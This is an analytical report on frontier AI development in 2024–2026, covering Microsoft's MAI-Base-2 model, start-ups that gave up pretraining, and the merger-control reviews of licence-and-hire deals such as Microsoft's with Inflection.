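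On 15 October 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished pretraining a much larger model, MAI-Base-2. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, divides parts of the network into many sections and sends each piece of text through only a few of them, so the model can store a great deal while using fairly little computing power for each piece of text. Pretraining took 38 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

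The table compares this with Microsoft's two earlier efforts. The figures for MAI-Base-1, which Microsoft developed into MAI-Thinking-1, come from Lockwood's *mai 1*. GB200 chips are newer and considerably faster than H100s.

| Model | Made public | Parameters in total | Parameters used at a time | Chips used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | not published | not published | about 15,000 H100 |
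| MAI-Base-1 | June 2026 | 1 trillion | 35 billion | 8,192 GB200 |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 80 billion | 16,000 GB200 |

### How close MAI-Base-2 is to the frontier

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told employees that MAI-Base-2 was better than the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. According to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report, Microsoft privately tested how well both models predict patterns in data, relying on technical information about OpenAI's models that it holds as a partner. Suleyman also said that MAI-Base-2 needed a twelfth of the computation of a DeepSeek model, but didn't specify which one.

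Suleyman had an obvious reason to praise his own division's work, but he also had a reason to be careful, because Microsoft owns a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion. The bigger problem in October was that outsiders could not repeat the test.

A better comparison followed in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that frontier developers all report their models' log-perplexity and agree on limits that they would not pass until safety monitoring had caught up. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes a text, finds the probability that the model assigned to each word or piece of a word that actually came next, then averages the logarithms of these probabilities and reverses the sign. A model that predicts better has a lower score.

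Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Suleyman responded the same day with a score of 0.819 for MAI-Base-2 on OpenAI's set of texts, where lower is better. OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, so MAI-Base-2 improved on GPT-4 by slightly more than GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8.

Suleyman now described MAI-Base-2 as "in the same ballpark" as the model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, a weaker claim than he had made to employees five weeks earlier. The difference may come from the choice of texts, since one model can do better than another on some texts and worse on others. By either account, Microsoft's pretraining had come close to a model that OpenAI launched in July 2026, but not to OpenAI's latest.

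These scores describe the models before reinforcement learning. Microsoft has built its own software, called Rocket, for that stage. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently* reports that after such training MAI-Base-2 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.8, which was no longer Anthropic's newest Opus model, on a combined measure of reasoning. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (17 November 2026) reports that Microsoft's new programming model, MAI Code 2, reached 96 per cent of the performance of the newer Opus 5.5 at a twentieth of the price. Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, for general reasoning.

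Suleyman's spring estimate therefore looks too cautious for pretraining, where Microsoft came near the frontier in about half a year. It may still prove right for finished models. By mid-November Microsoft was selling models that came close to the best ones at a much lower price, but it had not yet released one that led the field in general reasoning.

### Whether the attempt ended, moved or grew

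Inflection's frontier attempt ended in March 2024, when its leaders and nearly all of its researchers left. They could not restart it at Microsoft because of the contract with OpenAI, so for about 20 months they worked on Copilot and on models of limited size. Because of this gap, Inflection's attempt did not simply move to Microsoft, even though the same two people ran both. During the gap there was one fewer frontier attempt than before.

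The superintelligence team of November 2025 is better counted as a new attempt, because it had different chips, different aims and many different people. On a strict test, Microsoft's entry would date from October 2026, when MAI-Base-2 came close to OpenAI's models, or later if only finished models count. The deal therefore removes one developer from the count in 2024, and Microsoft's programme adds one between one and a half and two and a half years later.

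Inflection might have left the frontier even without the deal. The CMA heard from people involved in the deal that the company was struggling to develop Pi to the standard needed to compete with the leading models. They had an interest in making Inflection look weak, because regulators worry less about the loss of a weak competitor. But the cost of staying at the frontier also suggests that Inflection might have left. Anthropic's computing bill for a single quarter of 2026 was more than six times what Inflection had raised in total before the deal. With so few users and little prospect of income, Inflection would have had trouble raising money on that scale. The deal probably brought its exit forward by a year or two.

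Anyone worried about critical attempts has more reason to watch Microsoft in 2026 than they had to watch Inflection in 2023, because Microsoft's programme is larger and more ambitious. Microsoft can pay for training runs that Inflection could never have afforded. Inflection wanted to make a good companion, while Microsoft's team is working towards superintelligence, although Suleyman rejects the idea of a race to AGI and promises caution.

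It is uncertain how much of this Microsoft owes to the people from Inflection. White gives them and their technology a great deal of credit, telling Tech Brew that Microsoft could train models with hundreds of billions of parameters because it had licensed Inflection's code. White was selling the same technology to other customers, so this is not a neutral opinion. Still, it fits the CMA's finding that the team's shared know-how was central to the deal. Suleyman and Simonyan also set the programme's direction and led it when it began.

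Other facts reduce the share of this work that can be credited to Inflection's staff. Microsoft had trained its own language models before 2024, including one with 17 billion parameters. Its employees described MAI-1 as a Microsoft model from the beginning. The superintelligence team recruited from five other leading laboratories, and by August 2026 its leader was Ali Farhadi, formerly the head of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes Farhadi's long-term mission as making Microsoft self-sufficient in AI. Other researchers from the Allen Institute also joined. MAI-Base-2 came two and a half years after the deal, by which time most of the technology Microsoft had licensed must have been out of date.

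Microsoft would probably have started a frontier programme without the Inflection team. It had the money, and it had a strong motive because it depended on a single supplier for its most important technology. A contractual restriction held it back, and hiring 70 people did not remove it. The deal gave Microsoft an experienced group that could train models within the limits and was ready to expand when they were lifted, which may have saved it a year.

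## Developers that stopped training frontier models

Inflection was one of several well-funded developers that gave up training large general-purpose models. Adept and Character.AI stopped in the summer of 2024, each after a larger company hired its founders. Aleph Alpha stopped competing at about the same time, but without such a deal. The Chinese developers 01.AI and Baichuan turned to other work around early 2025, as DeepSeek rose. In January 2026, Apple chose Google's Gemini as the basis for its next models.

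Between them, the start-ups gave two main reasons for stopping. Staying at the frontier cost more each year than they could expect to raise, and other developers were giving away models good enough to build on.

### Costs that grew faster than the money

Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

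Character.AI raised a total of $193 million as a model developer, Adept raised $414 million (Albergotti, 2024, *Investors in Adept AI will be paid back*), and Aleph Alpha raised about $520 million (Hemmadi, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to merge in sovereign AI push*). The table compares these totals with Anthropic's computing costs, which were $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

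| Developer | Total raised | Share of Anthropic's 2023 computing bill | Days of Anthropic's computing at its late-2026 rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | $193 million | 45% | about 2 |
| Adept | $414 million | 96% | about 4 |
| Aleph Alpha | $520 million | 120% | about 5 |

The last column makes the gap look somewhat larger than it was, because Anthropic also uses its computers to serve paying customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, of which about $4.1 billion went to research and training. But these companies also had to pay staff, and none could have matched Anthropic's 2023 computing budget for much more than a year.

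Most start-ups pay for training by selling shares. When training costs quadruple every year, they have to sell much larger stakes unless their valuations rise as quickly. Investors put $150 million into Character.AI in 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, so they received roughly 15 per cent of the company. For its budget to grow as fast as Anthropic's, Character.AI would have needed $600 million in 2024 and $2.4 billion in 2025. Raising those sums by selling another 15 per cent each year would have required valuations of $4 billion and then $16 billion. Google's deal in August 2024 valued the company at about $2.5 billion. At that valuation, Character.AI would have had to sell 24 per cent of the company to raise the $600 million, and nearly all of it to raise the next year's $2.4 billion.

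A developer can keep training frontier models if its sales grow as fast as its costs, as they did at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' combined annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion two years later and $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

By 2026 the leaders could also borrow very large sums. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was still below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind that programme. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the possible losses on $30 billion of this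 debt. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on the largest part that Broadcom covered and 8.5 per cent on the part it didn't, which also ranks last for repayment. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing at the frontier. The shortage of money that pushed start-ups out therefore affected developers behind the frontier rather than the whole field. Broadcom and Google backed Anthropic's debts because they profit when it uses more chips. No supplier had as much reason to back the debts of a company the size of Adept.

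Some developers behind the frontier kept training models. In 2025, MiniMax was spending about six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly twelve times. Both went public in January 2026. The total Adept raised would have covered about a year of MiniMax's spending. A company could train near the frontier on such a budget only if its investors tolerated losses several times its revenue and then put in more money.

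### What free models changed

A start-up can download an open-weight base model instead of pretraining its own, and spend its money on the later training that fits the model to a product. Pretraining then makes sense only if the start-up's own model would earn enough extra income, compared with the best free model, to cover the cost.

Kai-Fu Lee, the former head of Google China who founded 01.AI, said in 2025 that a company needed "hundreds of millions of users" to justify pretraining a model, according to The Decoder's *Kai-Fu Lee says OpenAI's Sam Altman "probably not sleeping well"*. He said Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and ByteDance could justify it, "but the rest of us can't".

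Character.AI's figures suggest that Lee had the right order of magnitude. It had 20 million monthly users in February 2025 and later that year was earning about $30 million a year, or $1.50 per user, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. MiniMax's computing for research and development cost about $190 million on an annual basis in 2025. A programme of that size would cost $9.50 per user with 20 million users, more than six times what Character.AI earned per user, and 95 cents per user with 200 million.

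Free open-weight models also have to be good enough to replace a developer's own, and by 2026 they were not far behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models on tests of hacking ability. If the gap is similar for other skills, a start-up that expects its own model to trail the frontier by a year would be better off downloading an open-weight model.

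### Adept

Former OpenAI and Google researchers founded Adept to build agents, AI systems that operate software on a user's behalf. A recruiter could ask Adept's system to find candidates on LinkedIn and copy their profiles into a database. Adept trained its own models for this. In autumn 2023 it released Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B, each with about 8 billion parameters, and described Fuyu-8B as a small version of the model behind its product. The last large model it announced was Fuyu-Heavy, in January 2024.

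On 28 June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, along with four other co-founders and some of their colleagues. They joined a group working towards AGI under Rohit Prasad, and Amazon licensed Adept's agent technology, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Hires Top Executives From AI Startup Adept for AGI Team* (2024).

Adept's stated reason was that pursuing both general intelligence and an agent product "would've required spending significant attention on fundraising for our foundation models", according to its statement in GeekWire's *Amazon hires founders from well-funded enterprise AI startup Adept*. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products build on. *Amazon Onboards Adept* reports that Adept had also explored selling itself outright to several companies, including Meta.

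The deal left the remaining company with less money than Microsoft's deal left Inflection. Albergotti reported that Adept would get about $25 million, while investors would roughly recover their $414 million. Luan oversaw the arrangement because the founders did not want their backers to lose money. Albergotti argued that people who may want to start another company can't risk leaving venture capitalists with a loss.

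About a third of Adept's staff stayed. The company said it would concentrate on agents for businesses, using the models it already had. *Big AI thins out the competition as startups quit the race* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that by October 2024 Adept was giving up model development. There is no sign that it has started again.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play celebrities and invented characters. The company trained its own language model, used it in its chatbots and trained it further on people's conversations. The founders thought they needed to control every stage to reach what the company called "personalized superintelligence".

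On 2 August 2024, Character.AI announced that both founders were returning to Google. About 30 of its researchers went too, leaving around 100 other employees under an interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, previously the company's general counsel. Google received a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's current language model technology, and Character.AI received an undisclosed amount of new funding, Reuters reported. Google also bought out the venture investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the previous year's, according to Axios' *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (2024).

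In its announcement, quoted on Simon Willison's blog (2024), Character.AI attributed the change to the supply of free and rented models: "many more pre-trained models are now available". The company said it would make greater use of other developers' models "alongside our own", but did not say whether it would continue pretraining. Two months later, Perella told the Financial Times that the company was abandoning its efforts to build large language models, saying that competing had become "insanely expensive" and that frontier training was "difficult to finance on even a very large start-up budget".

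Lazzaro noted that this news came out on the same day as OpenAI's latest funding round. That round raised $6.6 billion, 34 times as much as Character.AI had raised in total.

Since then Character.AI has run its service on other developers' models and sold subscriptions at $9.99 a month. In 2025 it was looking for a buyer or new investors because running large models is expensive even for a company that no longer trains them. Shazeer went on to co-lead Gemini. His move strengthened Google's existing frontier programme but did not replace the one Character.AI had ended.

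### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha stopped training frontier models without a large company hiring its team. In April 2022 it had released Luminous, a family of models that handled images and text in five languages. After ChatGPT was released, German politicians and newspapers treated the company as Germany's rival to OpenAI, although it still had only about 60 employees in 2023.

In November 2023 Aleph Alpha announced that it had raised more than $500 million, but much of this was not money it could freely spend on training. Bergen (2024), in *This German startup is Europe’s best hope for developing AI advancement*, found that investors paid only €110 million for shares. Another €300 million was a ten-year research grant from the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, and the rest was guaranteed revenue from investors. If paid evenly, the grant comes to €30 million a year, less than a tenth of what Anthropic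 spent on computing in 2023.

Around the end of August 2024, Aleph Alpha announced that it would concentrate on PhariaAI, its software for using any developer's models. It no longer tried to outperform OpenAI or Meta. Its founder and chief executive, Jonas Andrulis, said, "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model ..." The government of Baden-Württemberg, one of the company's main customers, was already using Aleph Alpha's model for one part of its system and a model from the French developer Mistral for another.

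Aleph Alpha continued to train some models. With PhariaAI, it introduced two 7-billion-parameter models to succeed Luminous, and its researchers later worked on models that read text as raw bytes instead of using a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. *A Family of LLMs Liberated from Static Vocabularies* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model of this kind, trained from scratch on nearly 4 trillion words, about a third of the data Meta used for each of its Llama 3.1 models in 2024. For a 70-billion-parameter version, the researchers saved much of the training by adapting the main part of Meta's free model, using only about 120 billion words. This work is research on a new design, at a scale far below the frontier.

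Most of Aleph Alpha's staff stayed after the change of strategy, but its leadership left. Schwarz Group, which owned about a fifth of the company, gained influence over it, and Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in October 2025. The company cut around 50 jobs in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha*. Andrulis left the company entirely and announced a new AI start-up with the consulting firm Roland Berger. Aleph Alpha then agreed to join Cohere.

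### 01.AI and Baichuan

Chinese commentators used to call six start-ups the "six tigers" of large models: Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, 01.AI and Baichuan. Two of them have since stopped competing in general-purpose models.

01.AI released its last large model, Yi-Lightning, in October 2024. Lee was still confident about pretraining that month. He told TMTPost (2024) that "financing and chips will not be a problem" for any of the six companies with enough talent and determination, but predicted that high costs might leave fewer companies pretraining models.

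Two months later 01.AI broke up the teams that did this work, though accounts differ on how. TechNode's *01.AI refutes rumors of selling teams to Alibaba* (2025) cited a report by the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company had laid off its entire pretraining and infrastructure teams in mid-December, including staff in Silicon Valley. By the end of the month the pretraining team had offers from Tongyi, the Alibaba division that makes the Qwen models, and the infrastructure team had offers from Alibaba Cloud. Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* cited sources who said Alibaba had agreed a price for about 60 people. Lee denied any sale and said that staff who wanted to train very large models had joined a laboratory that 01.AI was setting up with Alibaba, which was also a major investor in 01.AI.

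Which version is right makes little difference to the number of frontier attempts, because Alibaba led the joint laboratory and already had its own frontier programme. Lee said in KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI’s pivot* that only technology giants could afford very large models, and that 01.AI would train nothing bigger than Yi-Lightning. Under the plan, Alibaba would train the large models and 01.AI would use them as teacher models for smaller, cheaper ones.

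This plan to keep training smaller models did not last long. DeepSeek released a powerful open-weight model in January 2025, and the heads of Chinese companies began asking for it by name. By March, 01.AI had stopped training its own language models and was adapting DeepSeek's for customers in finance, gaming and law. It still fine-tunes open-weight models and sells them to businesses with software for managing data, according to *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company plans to sell shares in Hong Kong in 2027.

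Baichuan's founder, Wang Xiaochuan, also gave up general-purpose models for medical AI after DeepSeek's success. Huxiu's *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026) points out that Wang had wanted to work on medicine for years and had said so publicly in 2024, so DeepSeek's success may have influenced the timing of the switch more than the choice of medicine.

Both cases suggest that entries and exits are connected. DeepSeek added a strong competitor and, by giving its model away, removed the reason for weaker developers to keep training their own.

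The other four tigers faced the same free competitor as 01.AI but were still developing general-purpose models in July 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax had gone public, investors valued Moonshot at about 330 billion yuan (roughly $45 billion), and StepFun continued despite weaker results. In March 2025, Lee had expected only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance to survive among China's model makers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025).

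### Apple

Lack of money cannot explain Apple's decision to base the next generation of its foundation models on Gemini, which Apple and Google announced jointly in January 2026. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. Apple had trained its own foundation models, including one of about 3 billion parameters that runs on its phones and a larger one for its data centres. The head of the team responsible, Ruoming Pang, left for Meta in July 2025.

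Apple gave up, at least for one generation, on basing its products on a large model it had pretrained itself. It earns enough to fund a frontier programme many times over, but it would have had to catch up first. For $1 billion, it could have a leading developer's model immediately, while Anthropic was spending several times that amount each year. The agreement covered the models behind Apple's products and did not require Apple to stop all training of its own. It is also doubtful that Apple had been close enough to the frontier for this to count as an exit.

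### Why valuations are a poor guide to exits

S&P Global's *Generative AI funding* (2026) covered a larger group of 14 start-ups, most of them model developers, which its analysts had listed two years earlier as leaders in generative AI. By February 2026, nine of the 14 had stalled. Three of the ten best-funded had gone bankrupt, lost their staff to a larger company or become "hollowed out" in some other way. Most of the others, except OpenAI and Anthropic, had raised no money since or had changed strategy substantially when they could not keep pace with the leaders.

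S&P Global measured the growth of valuations, which it calls a "crude benchmark", so its findings don't show that nine developers left the frontier. A valuation is the price investors agreed on when a company last raised money. It doesn't directly measure whether the company trains models, and the two can move in opposite directions. Character.AI's valuation rose from $1 billion to $2.5 billion in the deal after which it gave up pretraining. Cohere's more than doubled while it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Google.

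A company's valuation can also stay the same for years because nobody has bought shares, regardless of its engineering work. Some companies, including Aleph Alpha, never publish a valuation. Aleph Alpha's chair said the unusual structure of its funding made one difficult to calculate. Where S&P Global had no figure, it assumed a valuation of at least $1 billion.

The study is better evidence about financing than about who stopped training frontier models. It supports the idea that capital went to a few leaders and to young companies with specialised products, leaving those in the middle short of money. Finding out which of the nine had stopped would require checking when each last released a large model it had pretrained from scratch.

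### Whether these companies were forced out

Several of those involved describe stopping frontier training as a sensible business decision. Lee told Song (2026), in *对话李开复*, that base models were a war of resources and that the industry was bound to concentrate. 01.AI had to consider how much it would need to raise to come first and how likely it was to succeed. The change has gone well commercially so far. 01.AI took orders worth about 500 million yuan ($70 million) in 2025 and more than 1.5 billion yuan by May 2026, compared with revenue of just over 100 million yuan in 2024.

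Some evidence also indicates that money was still available, even to European developers without a technology giant's budget. Axios suggested that Character.AI's founders were tired of fundraising, which many engineers dislike even when investors are willing. Aleph Alpha turned down financing from Intel because it preferred German investors and did not want to be obliged to buy computing from its backers. People close to the company blamed its troubles on slow decisions as well as the cost of competing. Mistral raised €385 million a month after Aleph Alpha's big announcement, continued to release new models and reached a valuation of $6 billion by June 2024.

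But the new businesses are not strong enough to have tempted away a company that could afford to keep training frontier models. Character.AI was looking for a buyer within about a year of stopping. Aleph Alpha ended up with a tenth of a merged company. Even 01.AI's success may be fragile, since Huxiu reports that customers buy largely because they trust Lee personally, and that only half of its 2025 orders had become audited revenue by the end of the year.

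The researchers still wanted to build frontier models but had concluded that a start-up was the wrong place to do it. Luan, Shazeer and many of their colleagues, like much of 01.AI's pretraining team, moved to companies with the money to train larger models. Lee said that many of 01.AI's staff "still harbor dreams" of AGI and were welcome to pursue them at the joint laboratory with Alibaba.

These companies stopped training frontier models while they still had something to sell or another product to rely on, because they would next need large sums and their chances of catching up were poor. "Forced out" is therefore too strong if it means that they had run out of money and nobody would give them more. Waiting might have been worse for everyone involved. Adept's investors got their money back in 2024, and Albergotti thought they might otherwise have lost all of it.

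## How competition authorities judged the deals

Under merger control law, public authorities can review mergers between businesses and block them. Authorities in the UK, the European Union and Germany all concluded that Microsoft's deal with Inflection was a merger, although Microsoft had not bought the company. Only the UK authority went on to decide whether the deal harmed competition, and in September 2024 it found no such harm. That finding concerned Inflection's strength as a commercial rival and did not settle whether the deal had ended an attempt to build frontier AI.

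### What an authority has to establish

An authority first has to show that two businesses have joined. It then needs jurisdiction, which usually depends on how much business the companies do in its territory. If both conditions are met, it considers whether the merger is likely to weaken competition.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) sets out the UK merger tests as they stood that spring. The CMA had jurisdiction if the acquired business had UK turnover above £70 million, or if the two businesses together supplied at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK and the merger increased that share. In most cases it had to act within four months of a merger becoming public. If its first investigation found a realistic prospect of a "substantial lessening of competition", a longer one would follow.

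### How hiring a team became a merger

Microsoft told the CMA that employees are "factors of production" that any company can buy, and that Inflection still controlled Pi and its own technology.

UK law defines an enterprise as the activities of a business, or part of them, so a buyer can acquire one without acquiring a company. The Supreme Court had ruled in an earlier case that a firm acquires a business when it takes over a working combination of assets, but not when it buys equipment and hires staff separately. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have bought piece by piece on the open market, and whether the extra value came from the assets having worked together at Inflection.

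The CMA answered yes to both questions. Inflection's former staff had continued their work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. The CMA concluded that the team and its know-how would have amounted to an enterprise even without the licence. Weil, a law firm, called this a significant expansion in how the CMA used its powers, but added that not every transfer of employees would qualify.

### The 25 per cent test

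Inflection did not meet the turnover test, so the CMA had jurisdiction only if Microsoft and Inflection had a combined market share of at least 25 per cent. The CMA measured share by UK website visits, the same data that placed Pi tenth among 14 chatbots. Pi and Microsoft's Copilot each had no more than 5 per cent of visits, or at most 10 per cent together. The CMA reached a combined share of 60 to 70 per cent by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's, because Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019.

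Microsoft objected that the people it hired had no market share because Pi and its users had stayed behind. The CMA replied that Pi's position just before the deal was the best measure of what Microsoft had acquired. This measure gave the CMA jurisdiction largely because of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. It would not have done so if a company with no stake in a popular chatbot had hired the same team, though the CMA has wide discretion to choose another measure.

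### Why the CMA cleared the deal

The CMA considered whether the deal had weakened competition in consumer chatbots or in foundation models. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, was much smaller than the ninth-placed service. Microsoft's staff rarely mentioned Inflection in internal documents, and some rivals had never assessed it. Inflection saw Pi's emotional intelligence as its main advantage, but several competitors were not focusing on that quality or said other chatbots had it too.

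Small companies can matter to competition because of what they may do later. The CMA can object to the loss of a future product without proving that the product would have succeeded, so it also examined Inflection's ability to innovate. It acknowledged the talent of Inflection's engineers and managers but concluded that the company "did not have any strong innovation capabilities compared to its competitors".

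The part of the decision on foundation models covers only Inflection's plan to sell adapted versions of its models to businesses, which was at an early stage. The CMA contacted potential customers. One had considered testing Inflection's offering but thought rivals were developing faster, and another could identify nothing that made the offering stand out. The CMA concluded from this and the evidence on chatbots that Inflection put little pressure on other suppliers of models.

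The CMA accepted that the general intelligence and accuracy of Inflection's Pi were broadly comparable to those of many competitors. One competitor agreed that Inflection's published scores put it close to the leading chatbots, but noted that the company had released only limited results and that newer models had since matched or beaten them. Inflection could be near the frontier in capability and still have little effect on competitors' sales.

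The CMA came closest to addressing critical attempts when it examined internal documents from a company it did not name. In a few documents from late 2022 to mid-2023, the company referred to Inflection as a potential competitor in AGI. In later ones, it tended to stress the differences between itself and Inflection. The CMA used the documents only as evidence of how closely the two companies competed.

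### What would have happened without the deal

An authority judges a merger against what would probably have happened without it. The CMA used the conditions just before the deal, because nobody had given it evidence for an alternative. It considered Inflection's difficulties when judging how strong a competitor the company might become, but it did not have to decide whether Inflection would have paid for another frontier model. The decision therefore doesn't show whether Inflection would have kept developing frontier models for years without the deal or was about to stop anyway.

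The CMA did not consider whether new developers would replace Inflection either. Entry matters in a merger case because it can offset lost competition, and the CMA had found no such loss. Anyone counting frontier attempts needs to know about entry whether or not a merger harmed competition.

### The European Commission and Germany

The European Commission (2024) concluded that Microsoft had acquired everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in foundation models and chatbots. It considered this, together with Inflection's switch to other work, a structural change in the market and therefore a merger under EU law. This decision is more useful than the UK clearance for counting developers, because the Commission recognised that Inflection had left the market. But the idea that Microsoft took over Inflection's position fits poorly with what happened later, since Microsoft's contract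 with OpenAI kept the team from training frontier models for about 20 months.

The deal was too small for automatic EU review. In July 2024 the Commission invited member states to refer it, and seven did. On 3 September the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that a country cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests, and the Commission closed the case without a decision.

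The Netherlands was one of the seven. Its authority, the ACM, had worried that Microsoft was eliminating "an innovative new entrant", according to the ACM's *European Court of Justice takes away opportunity to assess acquisition by Microsoft*. The ACM believed Pi's user base had grown quickly, but the CMA's figures for early 2024 showed little growth. The CMA's figures deserve more weight because the ACM was asking for an investigation and had not completed one. The ACM used the case to argue for a "call-in power", which would let it examine selected deals below the normal thresholds and refer them to the Commission.

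In July 2025 the EU's General Court confirmed that countries with no merger control of their own can still refer deals. Debevoise's *Post-Illumina/Grail* (2025) notes that Luxembourg was the only such country.

A German rule meant for young companies with few sales lets the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, review a deal worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in Germany. The authority's *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024) describes the Inflection deal as a de facto takeover that exceeded this value. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users, so the authority closed the case in November 2024.

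### Microsoft's partnerships with OpenAI and Mistral

The UK inquiry into OpenAI began after a boardroom crisis that nearly led to a much larger transfer of staff. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two days later Microsoft announced that it had hired him to lead a new research laboratory. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to follow, and Microsoft publicly offered a job to any who wanted one. Altman returned to OpenAI on 21 November, so the transfer never happened.

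The CMA examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI through these events. UK law recognises three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to determine that policy, and a controlling interest. A move from one level to the next can count as a new merger. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and exerted a high degree of it, but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found other investors and, from January 2025, could buy some of its computing elsewhere. Because Microsoft had not moved to a higher level of control, the CMA had no jurisdiction. It was also too late to review how Microsoft gained material influence in 2019, when the CMA had seen no reason to investigate because OpenAI was not yet selling anything in the UK.

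The CMA's Microsoft-OpenAI inquiry took 15 months, and the partnership changed in the meantime. The law firm Macfarlanes suggests that the inquiry may have prompted some of the changes. Critics attributed the outcome to political pressure on the CMA, according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The CMA's head of mergers, Joel Bamford, said nobody should read the decision as "a clean bill of health". The CMA's published reasoning relies on OpenAI's reduced dependence on Microsoft's computing. That reduction was real, and it can explain the result without political pressure.

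The most important fact in the decision for counting frontier attempts is that OpenAI itself chose which models to develop and what research to pursue. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI's commercial plans did not merge the two companies' programmes.

The CMA closed its case on Microsoft's partnership with Mistral in May 2024, after finding that Microsoft did not have material influence over the French company. Microsoft had put €15 million into bonds that could convert into a stake of less than 1 per cent. Mistral had agreed to use some of Microsoft's computing capacity and to offer its models on Microsoft's cloud service, but it could still deal with other suppliers and distributors.

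The CMA opened five inquiries into AI partnerships and found that it had jurisdiction only in the Inflection case. In March 2025 the UK government said it would consult on making the share-of-supply and material-influence tests more predictable. Weil expected the CMA to go on treating some group hirings as mergers, because the proposals were about other parts of the law.

### The United States looks at licence-and-hire deals

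American companies must notify the authorities of mergers above a certain size, $133.9 million in 2026. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection far more than that, $650 million, of which $620 million was for the licence, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Whether a company has to notify the authorities of such a deal therefore depends less on the price than on whether a licence and job offers amount to acquiring a business.

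In January 2026, Mark Meador, a commissioner of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), warned against "creative deal structures" and said the FTC could examine a deal even if nobody had reported it to the agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). The next day the chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to check that companies were not evading review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) then pressed the FTC and the Justice Department to act, arguing that these deals consolidate the industry and could raise prices and stifle innovation.

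The most advanced American case concerns Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed technology from Groq and hired its founder and other executives. PYMNTS reported in September 2026 that the Justice Department had begun examining the deal soon after it was made and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, a finding against Nvidia could affect similar deals elsewhere. The case could therefore change the rules for AI developers, though it would not change how many there are, because Groq did not train frontier models.

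Even a successful challenge might not restore a lost competitor, because an authority can order a company to sell a subsidiary but can hardly send researchers back to an employer they chose to leave. By the time the CMA formally opened its Inflection inquiry in July 2024, the team had been at Microsoft for almost four months and Inflection had begun a different business.

### Why a clearance says little about the number of attempts

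Merger control covers only some of the ways an effort to build frontier AI can end, and authorities also review deals that don't change the number of such efforts.

| Event | Frontier attempts lost | Position under merger control |
|---|---|---|
| Google Brain and DeepMind, 2023 | 1 | Both groups already had the same owner |
| Microsoft and Inflection, 2024 | 1, until Microsoft began its own programme | Cleared in the UK; no review in the EU or Germany |
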